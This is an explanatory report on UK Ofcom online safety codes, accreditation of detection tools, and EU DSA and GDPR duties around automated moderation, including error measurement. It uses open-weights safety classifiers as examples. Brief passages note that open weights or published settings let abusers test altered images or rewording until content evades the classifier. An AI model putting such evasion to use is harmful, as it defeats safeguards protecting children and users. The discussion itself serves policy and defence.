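Ofcom's first code for illegal content contained only two proactive measures for social media and similar services. Both targeted known child sexual abuse material, one by matching images against hashes and the other by matching links against a list of web addresses. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed going much further. Under the proposal Smith considers most ambitious, relatively large platforms would have had to research whether suitable technology existed to detect fraud and some other illegal behaviour, and use it if it did. They would also have had to review the tools they already used for these purposes and, where feasible, make them meet Ofcom's criteria.

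The decisions that Ofcom published on 16 November 2026 are narrower. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) told the Commons that the minister for online safety had laid a new code and amendments to four existing codes before Parliament the same day. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) gives the new draft code's title as "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)". "Unknown" content is material that nobody has previously identified, so no database contains its hash.

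| Content | Technology | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Hash matching | Already in the codes; the new package extends it to more services and makes clear that it covers user-to-user pornography services |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Hash matching | Decided in May 2026, ahead of the rest |
| Known terrorist content | Hash matching | Before Parliament |
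| New child abuse images | Tools that can judge unseen images | Before Parliament; large platforms and publicly shared content only |
| Fraud | Automated detection | Dropped for now |

Parliament has 40 days to object to the codes. If neither House does, Ofcom can issue them, and they take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, expects that to happen in February 2027.

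Martin reports that Ofcom dropped fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. The measures Ofcom announced in November also omit its June 2025 proposals to detect grooming and illegal suicide content automatically. To prevent grooming, it instead wants services to stop strangers from contacting children, and to use highly effective age checks if they don't want to apply those limits to everyone. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on proactive technology for a wider range of harms.

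So few of the codes' recommendations apply to today's open-weights classifiers. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard classify text, while the codes' new recommendation for unseen content covers images. The forum can still use a text classifier to help meet its general duty to deal with illegal content, but this package doesn't recommend that it do so.

### Known images

A service can use hash matching without judging what an image shows, provided that it trusts whoever compiled the database. This is especially useful for intimate images, because a picture shared with consent may look exactly like one shared without it, and even a perfect image classifier could not tell them apart. Victims can identify images shared without consent by submitting hashes to a database such as StopNCII. Ofcom wants any alternative database to be at least as good. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that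 they had only weeks left to put the measures in place.

Terrorist material is harder, because a match can't settle whether a post is propaganda or journalism.

Neither consent nor a caption makes child abuse images lawful to share, so a classifier can, in principle, get much of the necessary information from the image itself. These images are therefore a more promising target for automated detection than fraud, where a false investment offer may use the same words as a real one.

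### Can an open-weights model find new abuse images?

Open-weights classifiers probably cannot yet detect child sexual abuse images to a standard that a platform could defend. Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 accept images, but neither appears to come with published results on real abuse images. A high score on a general test of sexual content would be poor evidence, because the difficult cases depend on whether the person shown is a child.

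The main obstacle is training data, which developers can't collect in the usual way because UK law makes it an offence to possess or distribute indecent images of children. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC found that the law now allows access in defined cases, but that few organisations are eligible to handle the material. Eligible organisations need secure premises or systems and formal agreements with authorised holders.

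A developer without access to abuse images could train on lawful substitutes. One part of the system might learn to recognise nudity from images of adults, and another to estimate age from ordinary photographs. The platform would then flag images that scored high for nudity and low for age. This might catch many clear cases, but it would struggle with a 17-year-old who looks 20, an adult who looks 16, or a picture without a face, and it might flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath. To find out how often the system made these mistakes, someone would have to test it on real abuse images, which raises the same legal problem as training on them.

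It also removes one of the main advantages of open weights, because the forum can't collect abuse images to retrain the model on.

Publishing a capable model would also create risks. An offender who had the weights could test altered versions of an image in private until one escaped detection. Someone could also steer an image generator towards illegal output by rewarding images that the classifier scored as more likely to be abusive. A company that hosts the model can vet its customers and look for suspicious patterns of queries, but the developer can do neither once the weights are public. An authorised body could still train a model and license the weights to vetted platforms to run on their own machines, but such a model would not be open in the ordinary sense.

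General image classifiers may still help a platform prioritise uploads for review. A forum that bans all sexual images could use Shieldstral to flag them and then remove them all, without estimating anyone's age. But since 7 April 2026, user-to-user services have had to report any child sexual abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, unless somebody has already reported it. ZwillGen's *New UK CSEA reporting rule takes effect* explains that this duty applies however the provider learned of the content. The duty does not itself require anyone to install a detection tool. The forum would need trained people to review flagged images, because deleting them all unseen might destroy evidence of abuse that should have been reported, and reporting them all unseen could send the agency ordinary family photos.

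### Technology notices

Section 121 of the Act gives Ofcom a stronger power, which it has not yet used. Ofcom can issue a technology notice ordering a particular service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse content. For terrorist content, the power covers only public communications. For child sexual abuse content, it also covers private messages, and Ofcom can instead order the service to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable tool.

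Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the provider and consider its response. It must also be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate. If it wants to require a specific tool, it must consider the effect on freedom of expression and the risk of breaching privacy law.

A tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy to be accredited. Ofcom sent the government its advice on those standards in May 2026, and the government published the final version on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. By mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool, according to Martin.

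The accreditation tests are separate from the criteria in the codes, but they are the fullest account of what Ofcom considers good evidence about a detection tool. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) groups the tests under four principles.

| Principle | Weight in overall score | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 30% | Test results, including the false positive rate; representative data; repeatable results; comparison with expert human judgment where possible |
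| Fairness | 30% | Checks for bias and steps to reduce it; consistent data processing; decisions whose reasons Ofcom and likely customers can understand |
| Robustness | 30% | Secure development; stable performance; recovery from failures; defences against attempts to fool the tool |
| Maintainability | 10% | Procedures for updates, monitoring, data retention and customer feedback |

Each principle contains several objectives, and assessors ask the developer questions about each objective. They award 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence is missing, inadequate or apparently misleading. The score for each objective is the percentage of possible points awarded. To pass, a tool needs at least 80 for its performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall.

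Suppose the performance-metrics objective has five questions. A developer with full marks on four and nothing on the fifth scores 20 out of 25, or exactly 80%. A developer with full marks on three and weak evidence on two scores 17 out of 25, or 68%, and fails. The requirement for 60% overall is redundant, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principles and each of them must already reach 60%.

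These scores measure the quality of the developer's evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean that the tool is right 80% of the time. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate (the share of harmless items that a tool wrongly flags), but the developer has to report that rate and use the results to show that the tool suits the environment it was designed for. There is a case for this flexibility, because a tool that wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand would produce ten false alarms on a site with 10,000 such images and a million on a service with a billion. But the word "minimum" may lead the public to expect a fixed level of accuracy, which the draft does not set.

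The human-judgment test covers only whether the developer compared the tool's outputs with expert opinion during testing, particularly in complex cases. It does not require a person to check each image before a platform removes it.

Ofcom first proposed that tools which passed this audit might also face independent performance tests. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing in its final advice. PUBLIC had estimated that setting up a scheme with such tests would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. These estimates cover the whole scheme and exclude the cost of installing a tool.

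The National Crime Agency wanted test data with explicit proportions of illegal and harmless material. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) that even if it prescribed the data, it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the results developers now submit from tests they choose themselves, and independent testing would have resolved it.

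### Accrediting a model that anyone can retrain

Ofcom has not excluded open models from accreditation, and says an open-source technology can be eligible if it has a clearly identified owner or other party responsible for its development and maintenance. It will accredit individual products rather than types of technology. Cyacomb, a company responding to the consultation, had suggested accrediting hash matching in general, but Ofcom refused, partly because this could undermine the purpose of checking each developer's work.

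Under that approach, Mistral or another named company could submit a particular release of an open-weights model for accreditation if it had the necessary evidence. A forum that trained the release further would have a different model and could not assume that the accreditation still applied. The further training might improve the model's results on football banter but worsen them on other content.

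PUBLIC suggested tying accreditation to a specific version. A significantly updated version would then need fresh accreditation before Ofcom could require it in a notice, while the original would keep its accreditation until it expired. Ofcom has yet to decide how updates will affect accreditation. Open weights make it easy to check which version is in use, since anyone can compute an exact hash of the model file and compare it with the hash of the accredited release.

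Accreditation of a policy-following classifier would have to cover the written rule and any threshold as well as the model file. Otherwise, a platform whose file matched the approved one could still run it with an untested rule.

A company that builds its product on somebody else's open model may never have seen the original training data. Under the draft standards, if a developer built a tool without access to the relevant data and has a valid reason for lacking evidence, Ofcom can leave certain questions or whole objectives out of the score, including the objectives on bias, data processing and comparison with human judgment. This might let a useful tool through, but it could also excuse an open model from the checks that outsiders most want to see. Ofcom also reserves the right to reject a tool if a court or the data protection regulator finds that its developer broke UK data protection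 law in building it.

### Privacy, free expression and small services

Most of the opposition to technology notices concerns encrypted messages. Ofcom received more than 800 responses to its consultation, 782 of which came through an Open Rights Group campaign supporting end-to-end encryption. Big Brother Watch and the Internet Society, among others, wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. Ofcom replied that the accuracy standards already help protect users' rights, and that it can judge the wider effects only when it knows which service would use the tool. It gave much the same answer to X, which wanted the audit to look more closely at conflicts with other laws.

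Ofcom's answer is reasonable for technology notices, since the same tool poses different risks on a public image board and in a private chat. It is less helpful for the codes, because the skilled person's report and the warning notice are safeguards for individual notices, and services will follow a code's recommendation without either.

The November package limits what the codes can demand of private services. The measure on new abuse images applies only to content that users share publicly. Ofcom said that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, so it did not recommend client-side scanning, which checks messages on a user's phone before encryption. The package's rules also don't apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, although high costs or the need for a redesign are not enough on their own to exempt a service. Platforms may instead judge an encrypted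 group as a whole by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with users' privacy.

Smith objects that the June 2025 proposals lacked legal certainty because they described how a platform should evaluate and configure a tool but set no concrete limits for its performance. Human rights law requires restrictions on expression to be clear, and users can't easily predict what a platform will remove if each platform decides for itself how many mistakes are acceptable. Ofcom has reduced the amount of lawful speech at stake by postponing coverage of fraud and other harms that depend heavily on context, but the same objection will arise with the consultation in spring 2027.

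The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026) argues that the current approach gives technology providers considerable power to devise the solutions but does little about the business models that cause much of the harm. Open weights could spread some of that power, because platforms would not have to buy detection from a large vendor, but they would not stop a platform from promoting scams to attract clicks.

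*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the concerns of the Act's loudest critics include its effect on small, low-risk forums and the removal of lawful posts. Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom is too slow and cautious. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence and take account of human rights law before it acts. It must also assess how each code would affect small and micro businesses, but it doesn't always exempt them. For example, its 2026 measures on responding to public safety crises apply to high-risk services of any size.

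The football forum is too small to be covered by the measure on new abuse images, so it won't have to pay for a classifier to detect them. It will still be expected to ban any adult it finds sharing child abuse material or grooming a child, because that measure applies to every platform that hosts users' content.

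## What does an EU platform owe users when a classifier removes a post?

Suppose the football forum operates in the EU and automatically removes every post that scores above 0.8. The post about the man in the scarf scored 0.82, so the forum removes it seconds after the member uploads it, without anyone reading it. The DSA allows this, but the forum owes the member an explanation and, unless it is a small business, a way to appeal.

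The DSA sets some duties for all intermediaries, adds more for hosts, and adds further duties for online platforms, which are hosts that spread users' content to the public (Council of the EU, 2022). Article 19 exempts micro and small firms, as defined in a 2003 EU recommendation, from most of the platform duties, including the duty to protect minors under Article 28. A firm that outgrows the size limits normally keeps the exemption for another 12 months, but very large platforms are never exempt.

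| Duty | Who it covers | Micro and small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Describe moderation in the terms (DSA Article 14) | All intermediaries | Covered |
| Send a statement of reasons (DSA Article 17) | All hosts | Covered |
| Submit the statement to a public database (DSA Article 24(5)) | Online platforms | Exempt |
| Handle complaints with qualified staff (DSA Article 20) | Online platforms | Exempt |
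| Take part in out-of-court settlement (DSA Article 21) | Online platforms | Exempt |
| Restrict solely automated decisions (GDPR Article 22) | Anyone responsible for such decisions about people | Covered |

### What the terms must disclose

Under Article 14, the forum's terms must describe the restrictions it imposes and the tools it uses to moderate, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be clear enough for ordinary users to understand. If software removes posts and a person reviews the removal only when someone complains, the forum should disclose this in its terms.

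The article doesn't specify how much technical detail to give. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse online, notes in *A Guide to Transparency under the EU Digital Services Act* (2024) that the DSA doesn't say whether a service must name its tool, and that providers have some discretion to protect their moderation systems.

Discretion over what to disclose is more important for a forum using open weights. If the forum publishes the model version, the exact question and the threshold, members can test the system, but so can somebody who wants to reword a threat until it passes. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rule, disclose that removal is automatic, and share the exact settings only with regulators and dispute bodies.

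A policy-following classifier can apply the same wording that members see in the terms. In practice, its instructions may come to differ from the terms, because moderators will add lines when they notice mistakes. Suppose they add "Treat predictions of injury as threats." This may catch more real threats, but it also creates a restriction that members can't find in the published rules.

The forum must tell members about significant changes to its terms. The Tech Coalition recommends a formal process for deciding which changes are significant. A forum using a policy-following classifier should apply that process to the model's instructions too, because changing one word from "lenient" to "strict" could remove more posts than rewriting a whole clause.

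Article 14 also requires the forum to enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression. An open model lets the forum test its settings, but the forum has to run the tests and decide how many wrongful removals it can justify.

### The statement of reasons

The forum must send the member a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect, if it has the member's email address or other electronic contact details. The same duty applies if the forum demotes a post, restricts payments or suspends an account. The duty does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as bulk spam, or removals that an authority has ordered.

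For our post, the forum might fill in the required information as follows.

| Required information | What the forum might write | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction, and its territory and duration where relevant | "We removed your post everywhere, permanently" | The forum's software |
| Facts relied on, and whether a user's notice or the forum's own search led to the decision | "Our routine scan found a caption saying that somebody would put the man in hospital" | The model can help identify the facts; the forum's logs show how it found the post |
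| Use of automation in finding the post and deciding what to do | "Software did both, and no person reviewed the post" | The forum's logs |
| The law or clause of the terms, and why the post breaks it | "Rule 4 bans threats of violence, and we read the caption as a threat" | A policy-following model can supply a draft |
| Ways to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us, use a dispute body or go to court" | A template, which differs for small firms |

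The models differ most in how they help with the fourth row. Gpt-oss-safeguard can name the rule and explain how it applied it to the caption. With Shieldstral, the forum knows which rule led to the removal only if it asked about one rule at a time. With Llama Guard, the forum has to match a category code to a clause of its own terms.

Article 17 requires the reasons to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and to let the user make effective use of an appeal. A message that reads only "Your post scored 0.82" would not meet this requirement, because the member couldn't tell what to dispute. A better message would explain that the forum read the caption as the member's own threat, and that its rules allow warnings about other people's threats. The member could then reply that they had overheard the threat in a pub.

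Human moderators rarely have time to write such an explanation for every post, so a model that can draft one is useful. But the forum should check the draft before sending it. OpenAI advises against showing gpt-oss-safeguard's raw reasoning to ordinary users, and that reasoning may not explain the verdict. At a minimum, the forum's software can confirm that any words quoted in the explanation appear in the post.

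If the forum called the post illegal, it would have to cite the law and explain why the post broke it. The classifier checked only whether the post broke the forum's own rule, so it is usually safer for the forum to cite its terms as the reason for removal. A forum could give a policy-following model the text of a criminal statute, but it would still need someone who understood how courts apply that statute.

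### An entry in the public database

Unless the forum is exempt, Article 24(5) requires it to send its decision and statement of reasons, without undue delay and without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database doesn't include the removed post, so readers have to rely on the forum's description of what it did.

That description can be very general. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) explains that each entry has 35 fields, including a compulsory category with 17 possible values. Fourteen of these values name a type of harmful or illegal content, such as violence, and three are catch-alls. Platforms seldom fill in the optional fields that would add detail.

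The forum could correctly enter our post under "Violence" or "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", because a post that breaks the rule on threats also breaks the terms. Ranucci and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's terms and not on a law. The posts in those statements weren't necessarily lawful, since a post can break both the terms and the law. A platform can apply one set of terms across the EU without working out which country's criminal law covers each post.

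To test whether the 17 categories fit platforms' own rules, the researchers collected 447 English-language documents from 31 very large platforms and search engines and split them into passages. They then gave GPT-4.1, a proprietary OpenAI model, 20 worked examples and had it match categories to each passage, quoting its evidence and summarising its reasoning for each match. They did not match individual database entries to the rules behind them.

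Of the model's 6,225 category assignments, 21.4% were to the catch-all for other violations of the terms, more than to any other category. It was also the only category that appeared on all 31 services. The researchers conclude that the database's design and platforms' reluctance to give details may explain why so many entries are vague. Their strongest evidence is the database's own definitions, which don't depend on the model. For example, the catch-all has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, and those for age restrictions overlap with the separate category for protecting minors.

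The model's results are much less reliable. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages for comparison. About 30% of the model's category assignments matched those labels, and the model found 42.5% of the categories the researcher had marked. Some disagreements may be due to the annotator's mistakes or overlapping categories. The researchers treat the model as an exploratory tool.

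A platform should be wary of removing a post and then asking a language model to find a suitable clause. The model may return a plausible clause and a real quotation even if the clause had nothing to do with the removal. The platform can avoid this by recording the rule the classifier applied at the time.

The reason also can't be much more specific than the rule. Ranucci and colleagues describe an earlier study that matched 100 TikTok statements to clauses in TikTok's terms and found both were often broad. If the football forum's rule says only "Be respectful", a policy-following model can name that rule correctly and the member will still learn very little. Separate rules on threats, insults and warnings would be better, and would also give the classifier clearer instructions.

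### A complaint that software may not decide alone

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms. Someone who reported a post can use the same system if the platform left it up.

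Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints, and it can't make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't define the qualifications or set a minimum time for reviewing each case. Software can probably still sort complaints and suggest answers, but a system that automatically rejected every complaint about a post the classifier scored above 0.9 would break the rule.

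The reviewer can repeat the original test if the forum has kept its model version and settings, but the same inputs should produce much the same result, so rerunning the classifier doesn't count as a review. The reviewer needs information the classifier didn't have, such as the rest of the thread or the member's account of the conversation in the pub. A policy-following model could process that account too, but it couldn't establish whether the conversation took place.

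The forum has to find and pay the reviewers itself, and they need to understand the language and the context. Someone who knows the members' jokes about the man's drinking may be better qualified to judge this post than a lawyer who doesn't. A model that drafts good explanations can save the reviewers time, but it can also make a wrong decision look more convincing to them.

A complaint system also has to let users say what went wrong. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram fell short on this point and made it too difficult to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). Users who appealed couldn't explain their reasons or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

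Meta offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months to carry them out. For appeals, Meta must add a text box and let users attach up to three files. For reports of illegal content, it must

- make the reporting tool reachable within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20,
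- fill in known details, such as the web address and the name of a signed-in user,
- let users choose a common category, such as fraud, without giving a legal explanation,
- separate these reports from complaints about breaches of its own terms, and
- remove emotionally manipulative language, including prompts to consult a lawyer first.

These were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the DSA (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). The Commission closed the parts of its investigation that dealt with notices and appeals, but it told Ströbele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026) that this did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content.

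The text box and attachments would help our member explain what they overheard, but only if somebody reads them. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will review the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her group documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, and she told Ströbele Romero that account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. People brought these cases to a campaign group, so they can't be used to estimate how often Meta's appeals fail. Across all platforms, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts almost 50 million reversed decisions in two years.

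If the forum is a small firm, the member has no right to this complaint procedure. Article 12 still requires the forum, like every intermediary, to offer users a point of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but it doesn't require the forum to reconsider the removal.

### Taking the dispute outside the platform

A user of a larger platform can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator under Article 21. The body must charge users nothing or only a nominal fee, and should normally decide within 90 days, though it can extend this to 180 days in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

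The platform has to engage in good faith with the out-of-court dispute settlement body, but that body can't force it to restore the post. The user can also go to court at any stage.

Open weights could make the evidence easier to check. The forum could give the dispute body its exact rule, threshold and model version, and the body could download the model and repeat the test. But getting the same score of 0.82 would show only that the forum had followed its own procedure. The body would still have to decide whether the caption was a threat.

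### When the GDPR requires more than a machine's decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, discusses how this applies to moderation in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The guidelines were issued as a consultation draft, open for comments until 31 October 2025.

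The draft says that removing allegedly illegal content could significantly affect the user in some cases, but it doesn't specify which ones. It refers to earlier guidance under which a decision is significant if it could seriously affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

Removing one football post for a few hours would probably not affect the member significantly. Permanently banning the member might, especially if the forum mattered to their work or social life. Removing a single post could also have a significant effect if it was a trader's main listing or if the removal automatically led to a report to the police. The EDPB considers it likely that suspending people for repeated misuse of a platform may significantly affect their rights. A forum that bans members after three removals should therefore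 assess the effect of the ban as well as that of each removal.

Adding a moderator doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. The moderator must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a token check doesn't count. The EDPB, citing a 2023 Court of Justice judgment on credit scoring, also says that a decision can still be solely automated if the human "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. A moderator who sees 0.82 and approves the removal without considering the caption would provide little protection. The forum could ask moderators to judge some posts before seeing the score, and record how often they disagree with the classifier.

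If a decision falls under Article 22, the forum needs one of the article's exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract with the person, or authorisation by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The EDPB treats the DSA's procedure for handling users' notices as one such law. For a platform's own searches, it says only that the platform must check whether an exception applies. So the forum has a clearer legal basis for removing a post automatically if the man in the scarf reported it than if the classifier found it during a routine scan.

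Automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR can't rely on information about someone's health, religion or political opinions without explicit consent or a substantial public interest based in law. A forum that automatically bans people for posts about religion could struggle to meet either condition, even if its classifier is accurate.

The forum must also tell members that it makes automated decisions of this kind, and give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. A policy-following model makes this easier because the forum can describe the rule the model applies. The EDPB adds that automated detection and removal will probably require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce them. The forum can use the model's documentation as evidence, but it has to assess its own use of the model.

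Small firms have no general exemption from Article 22 of the GDPR. A forum with five employees doesn't have to run the DSA's complaint system, but it may still need a person with real authority to decide on permanent bans. It could let the classifier hide individual posts, with a quick way to restore them, and leave every ban to that person.

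## Can platforms measure a classifier's errors as the law requires?

A complaint can correct one wrongful removal but doesn't show how often a classifier makes mistakes, so the DSA requires platforms to publish error figures for their automated moderation. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is fairly easy to measure. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, takes much more work to measure because someone has to look for violations among millions of posts that it didn't flag.

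### What platforms must publish

Article 15 of the DSA requires online intermediaries to report at least once a year on any automated moderation they use, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and give these indicators for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

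At first, each platform chose its own format and measures, which made the reports hard to compare. The European Commission acknowledged this when it introduced common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Platforms have had to use the templates since 1 July 2025. The first reports from very large platforms in the new format covered July to December 2025. For other platforms, the first full year in the new format is 2026, and they have two months after it ends to publish. If the football forum had 60 employees, its report would be due by the end of February 2027.

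The template has rows for accuracy, precision and recall. A platform must fill in separate rows for each type of system, such as each classifier, and describe how it calculated the figures. It must also follow rules for counting content in more than one language. A video with German speech and English subtitles counts towards the German figures if the speech breaks the rule, and towards the English figures if the subtitles do. If only the images break the rule, the platform leaves the video out of the language figures.

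The template doesn't specify who decides whether a post really broke the rule, which posts to test the classifier on, or how many, and it doesn't require a margin of error. It's also unclear how to count a policy-following classifier. If the forum asks Shieldstral 20 questions about each post, it could report one classifier or 20, and a single average could hide a rule that the model applies badly.

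The instructions also call for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this figure would always be 100%, because the classifier can't have missed a post that it removed. A useful figure has to include the violations that stayed online.

### How a classifier can be 99% accurate and mostly wrong

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts in six months, and 50,000 of them break a rule. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of the posts that don't break the rule.

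| | Break the rule | Don't break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45,000 | 99,500 | 144,500 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,850,500 | 9,855,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 45,000 divided by 144,500, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the flagged posts are harmless. Accuracy is 99%, because the classifier correctly left 9,850,500 posts unflagged.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If 500,000 of the 10 million posts broke the rule and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 83%. A platform therefore can't publish a developer's reported precision as its own, because violations may be more common in the developer's test collection than on the platform.

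Accuracy can mislead just as badly on real comments. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human annotators had labelled about 100,000 of these toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed weren't toxic.

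### Why recall is expensive to measure

To estimate precision, the platform can have people judge a random sample of flagged posts. If it checked 1,000 of the 144,500 flagged posts in the example, its estimate would probably be within three percentage points of the true 31%.

To measure recall, the platform also needs to know how many violations the classifier missed. There are 5,000 among nearly 9.9 million unflagged posts, or about one in 2,000, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts should contain about five. If the reviewers find exactly five, a standard 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in sampling, runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 violations per 10,000 posts. Across all the unflagged posts, that means between 1,600 and 11,500 missed violations. Recall could then be anywhere from roughly 80% to 97%, which means the classifier could be missing as many as one violation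 in five or as few as one in 30.

Wei and colleagues calculate how many labels a better estimate needs. If p is the share of violations among the unflagged posts, then estimating p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample of about

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

posts. If one post in 1,000 is a violation, the platform needs 95,941 labels. Estimating the share to within 5% would take more than 1.5 million. In our example, where p is about 0.05%, the formula gives 189,000 labels, which would narrow recall to between 88% and 92%. At a minute per post, one full-time reviewer would need nearly two years.

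Breaking the figures down by language multiplies the number of labels needed. The sample size depends on how rare violations are and hardly at all on the total number of posts, so the Maltese figure can require as many labels as the German one. If violations were equally rare in all 24 languages, the platform would need about 4.5 million labels, though it could label every post in a language with few posts.

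Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when violations are rare. If they wrongly labeled one harmless post in 1,000 as a violation, they would find the five real violations in the sample of 10,000 and about ten false ones. The platform would then estimate the classifier's recall at 75% when the true figure is 90%. Having a second person check every apparent violation would remove most of these errors with little extra work.

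Labelling posts still costs money even when a classifier's weights are free. The platform could download a second classifier and use its outputs as labels, but that classifier also makes errors. If neither classifier flags posts containing a new slur, the platform will count those posts as correctly left alone.

A second classifier can still help reviewers decide where to look. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the platform groups unflagged posts by the classifier's score. People then label a random sample from each group, and the platform weights each result by the group's size. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels.

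Suppose the 100,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores contain 4,000 of the 5,000 missed violations. The platform could then label about 9,000 of those posts and 45,000 of the rest, and get the same margin of error with 54,000 labels as with 189,000. This example assumes a very good classifier. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the best version of the method saved up to half of the labelling on the news-site comments and between 15% and 42% on comments from Reddit.

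### What "accuracy" should mean

Wei and colleagues propose that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall. They base this partly on the EU AI Act, which also uses the word without defining it. The Act drew on guidelines from an EU expert group, which noted that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application and mentioned false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that the DSA's term should also refer to whatever measure suits the task.

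They also connect the two figures to fundamental rights. A false positive interferes with freedom of expression, while a false negative can leave discriminatory content online. Publishing both figures shows how a platform has balanced these harms. The link between recall and discrimination is clear for hate speech and weaker for spam or counterfeit goods, but the case for publishing both figures doesn't depend on that link.

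To measure a classifier's errors, a platform needs a standard for deciding which posts break the rules. Wei and colleagues consider the platform's own terms easier to use than the law, because the platform has already turned them into instructions for moderators. Measuring recall for illegal content is feasible only if someone can turn the law into guidelines that people without legal training can apply.

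The platform also has to choose which posts to test the classifier on. It could use everything visible on the service, or only the posts that users reported as illegal. The reported posts are a smaller set, and they matter legally because a notice can end a host's protection from liability. However, they leave out violations that nobody reported.

The researchers tested whether such a measurement was practical by looking for personal attacks in comments from December 2022 in six Reddit communities. They labelled 400 visible comments in each. Moderators had removed at most about 10% of the personal attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't read most of the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. The figure for r/legaladvice is probably much too high, since its moderators also remove many off-topic comments.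 The data didn't separate removals by software from removals by people, so the results describe moderation as a whole.

The study does show that outsiders can estimate how many violations a service misses by labelling a modest number of comments, at least when violations are common. Personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments, so they were far easier to sample than violations that occur once in 2,000 posts.

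The Commission's templates require both precision and recall, which meets the first part of the proposal. Platforms still choose the standard and the test set.

### The first figures in the common format

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to follow the templates. They compared the reports for the second half of 2025 from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same platforms had sent to the Commission's public database for that period.

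The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is an estimate of the share of violations among the items each platform tested, which readers can work out from the other three. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share is

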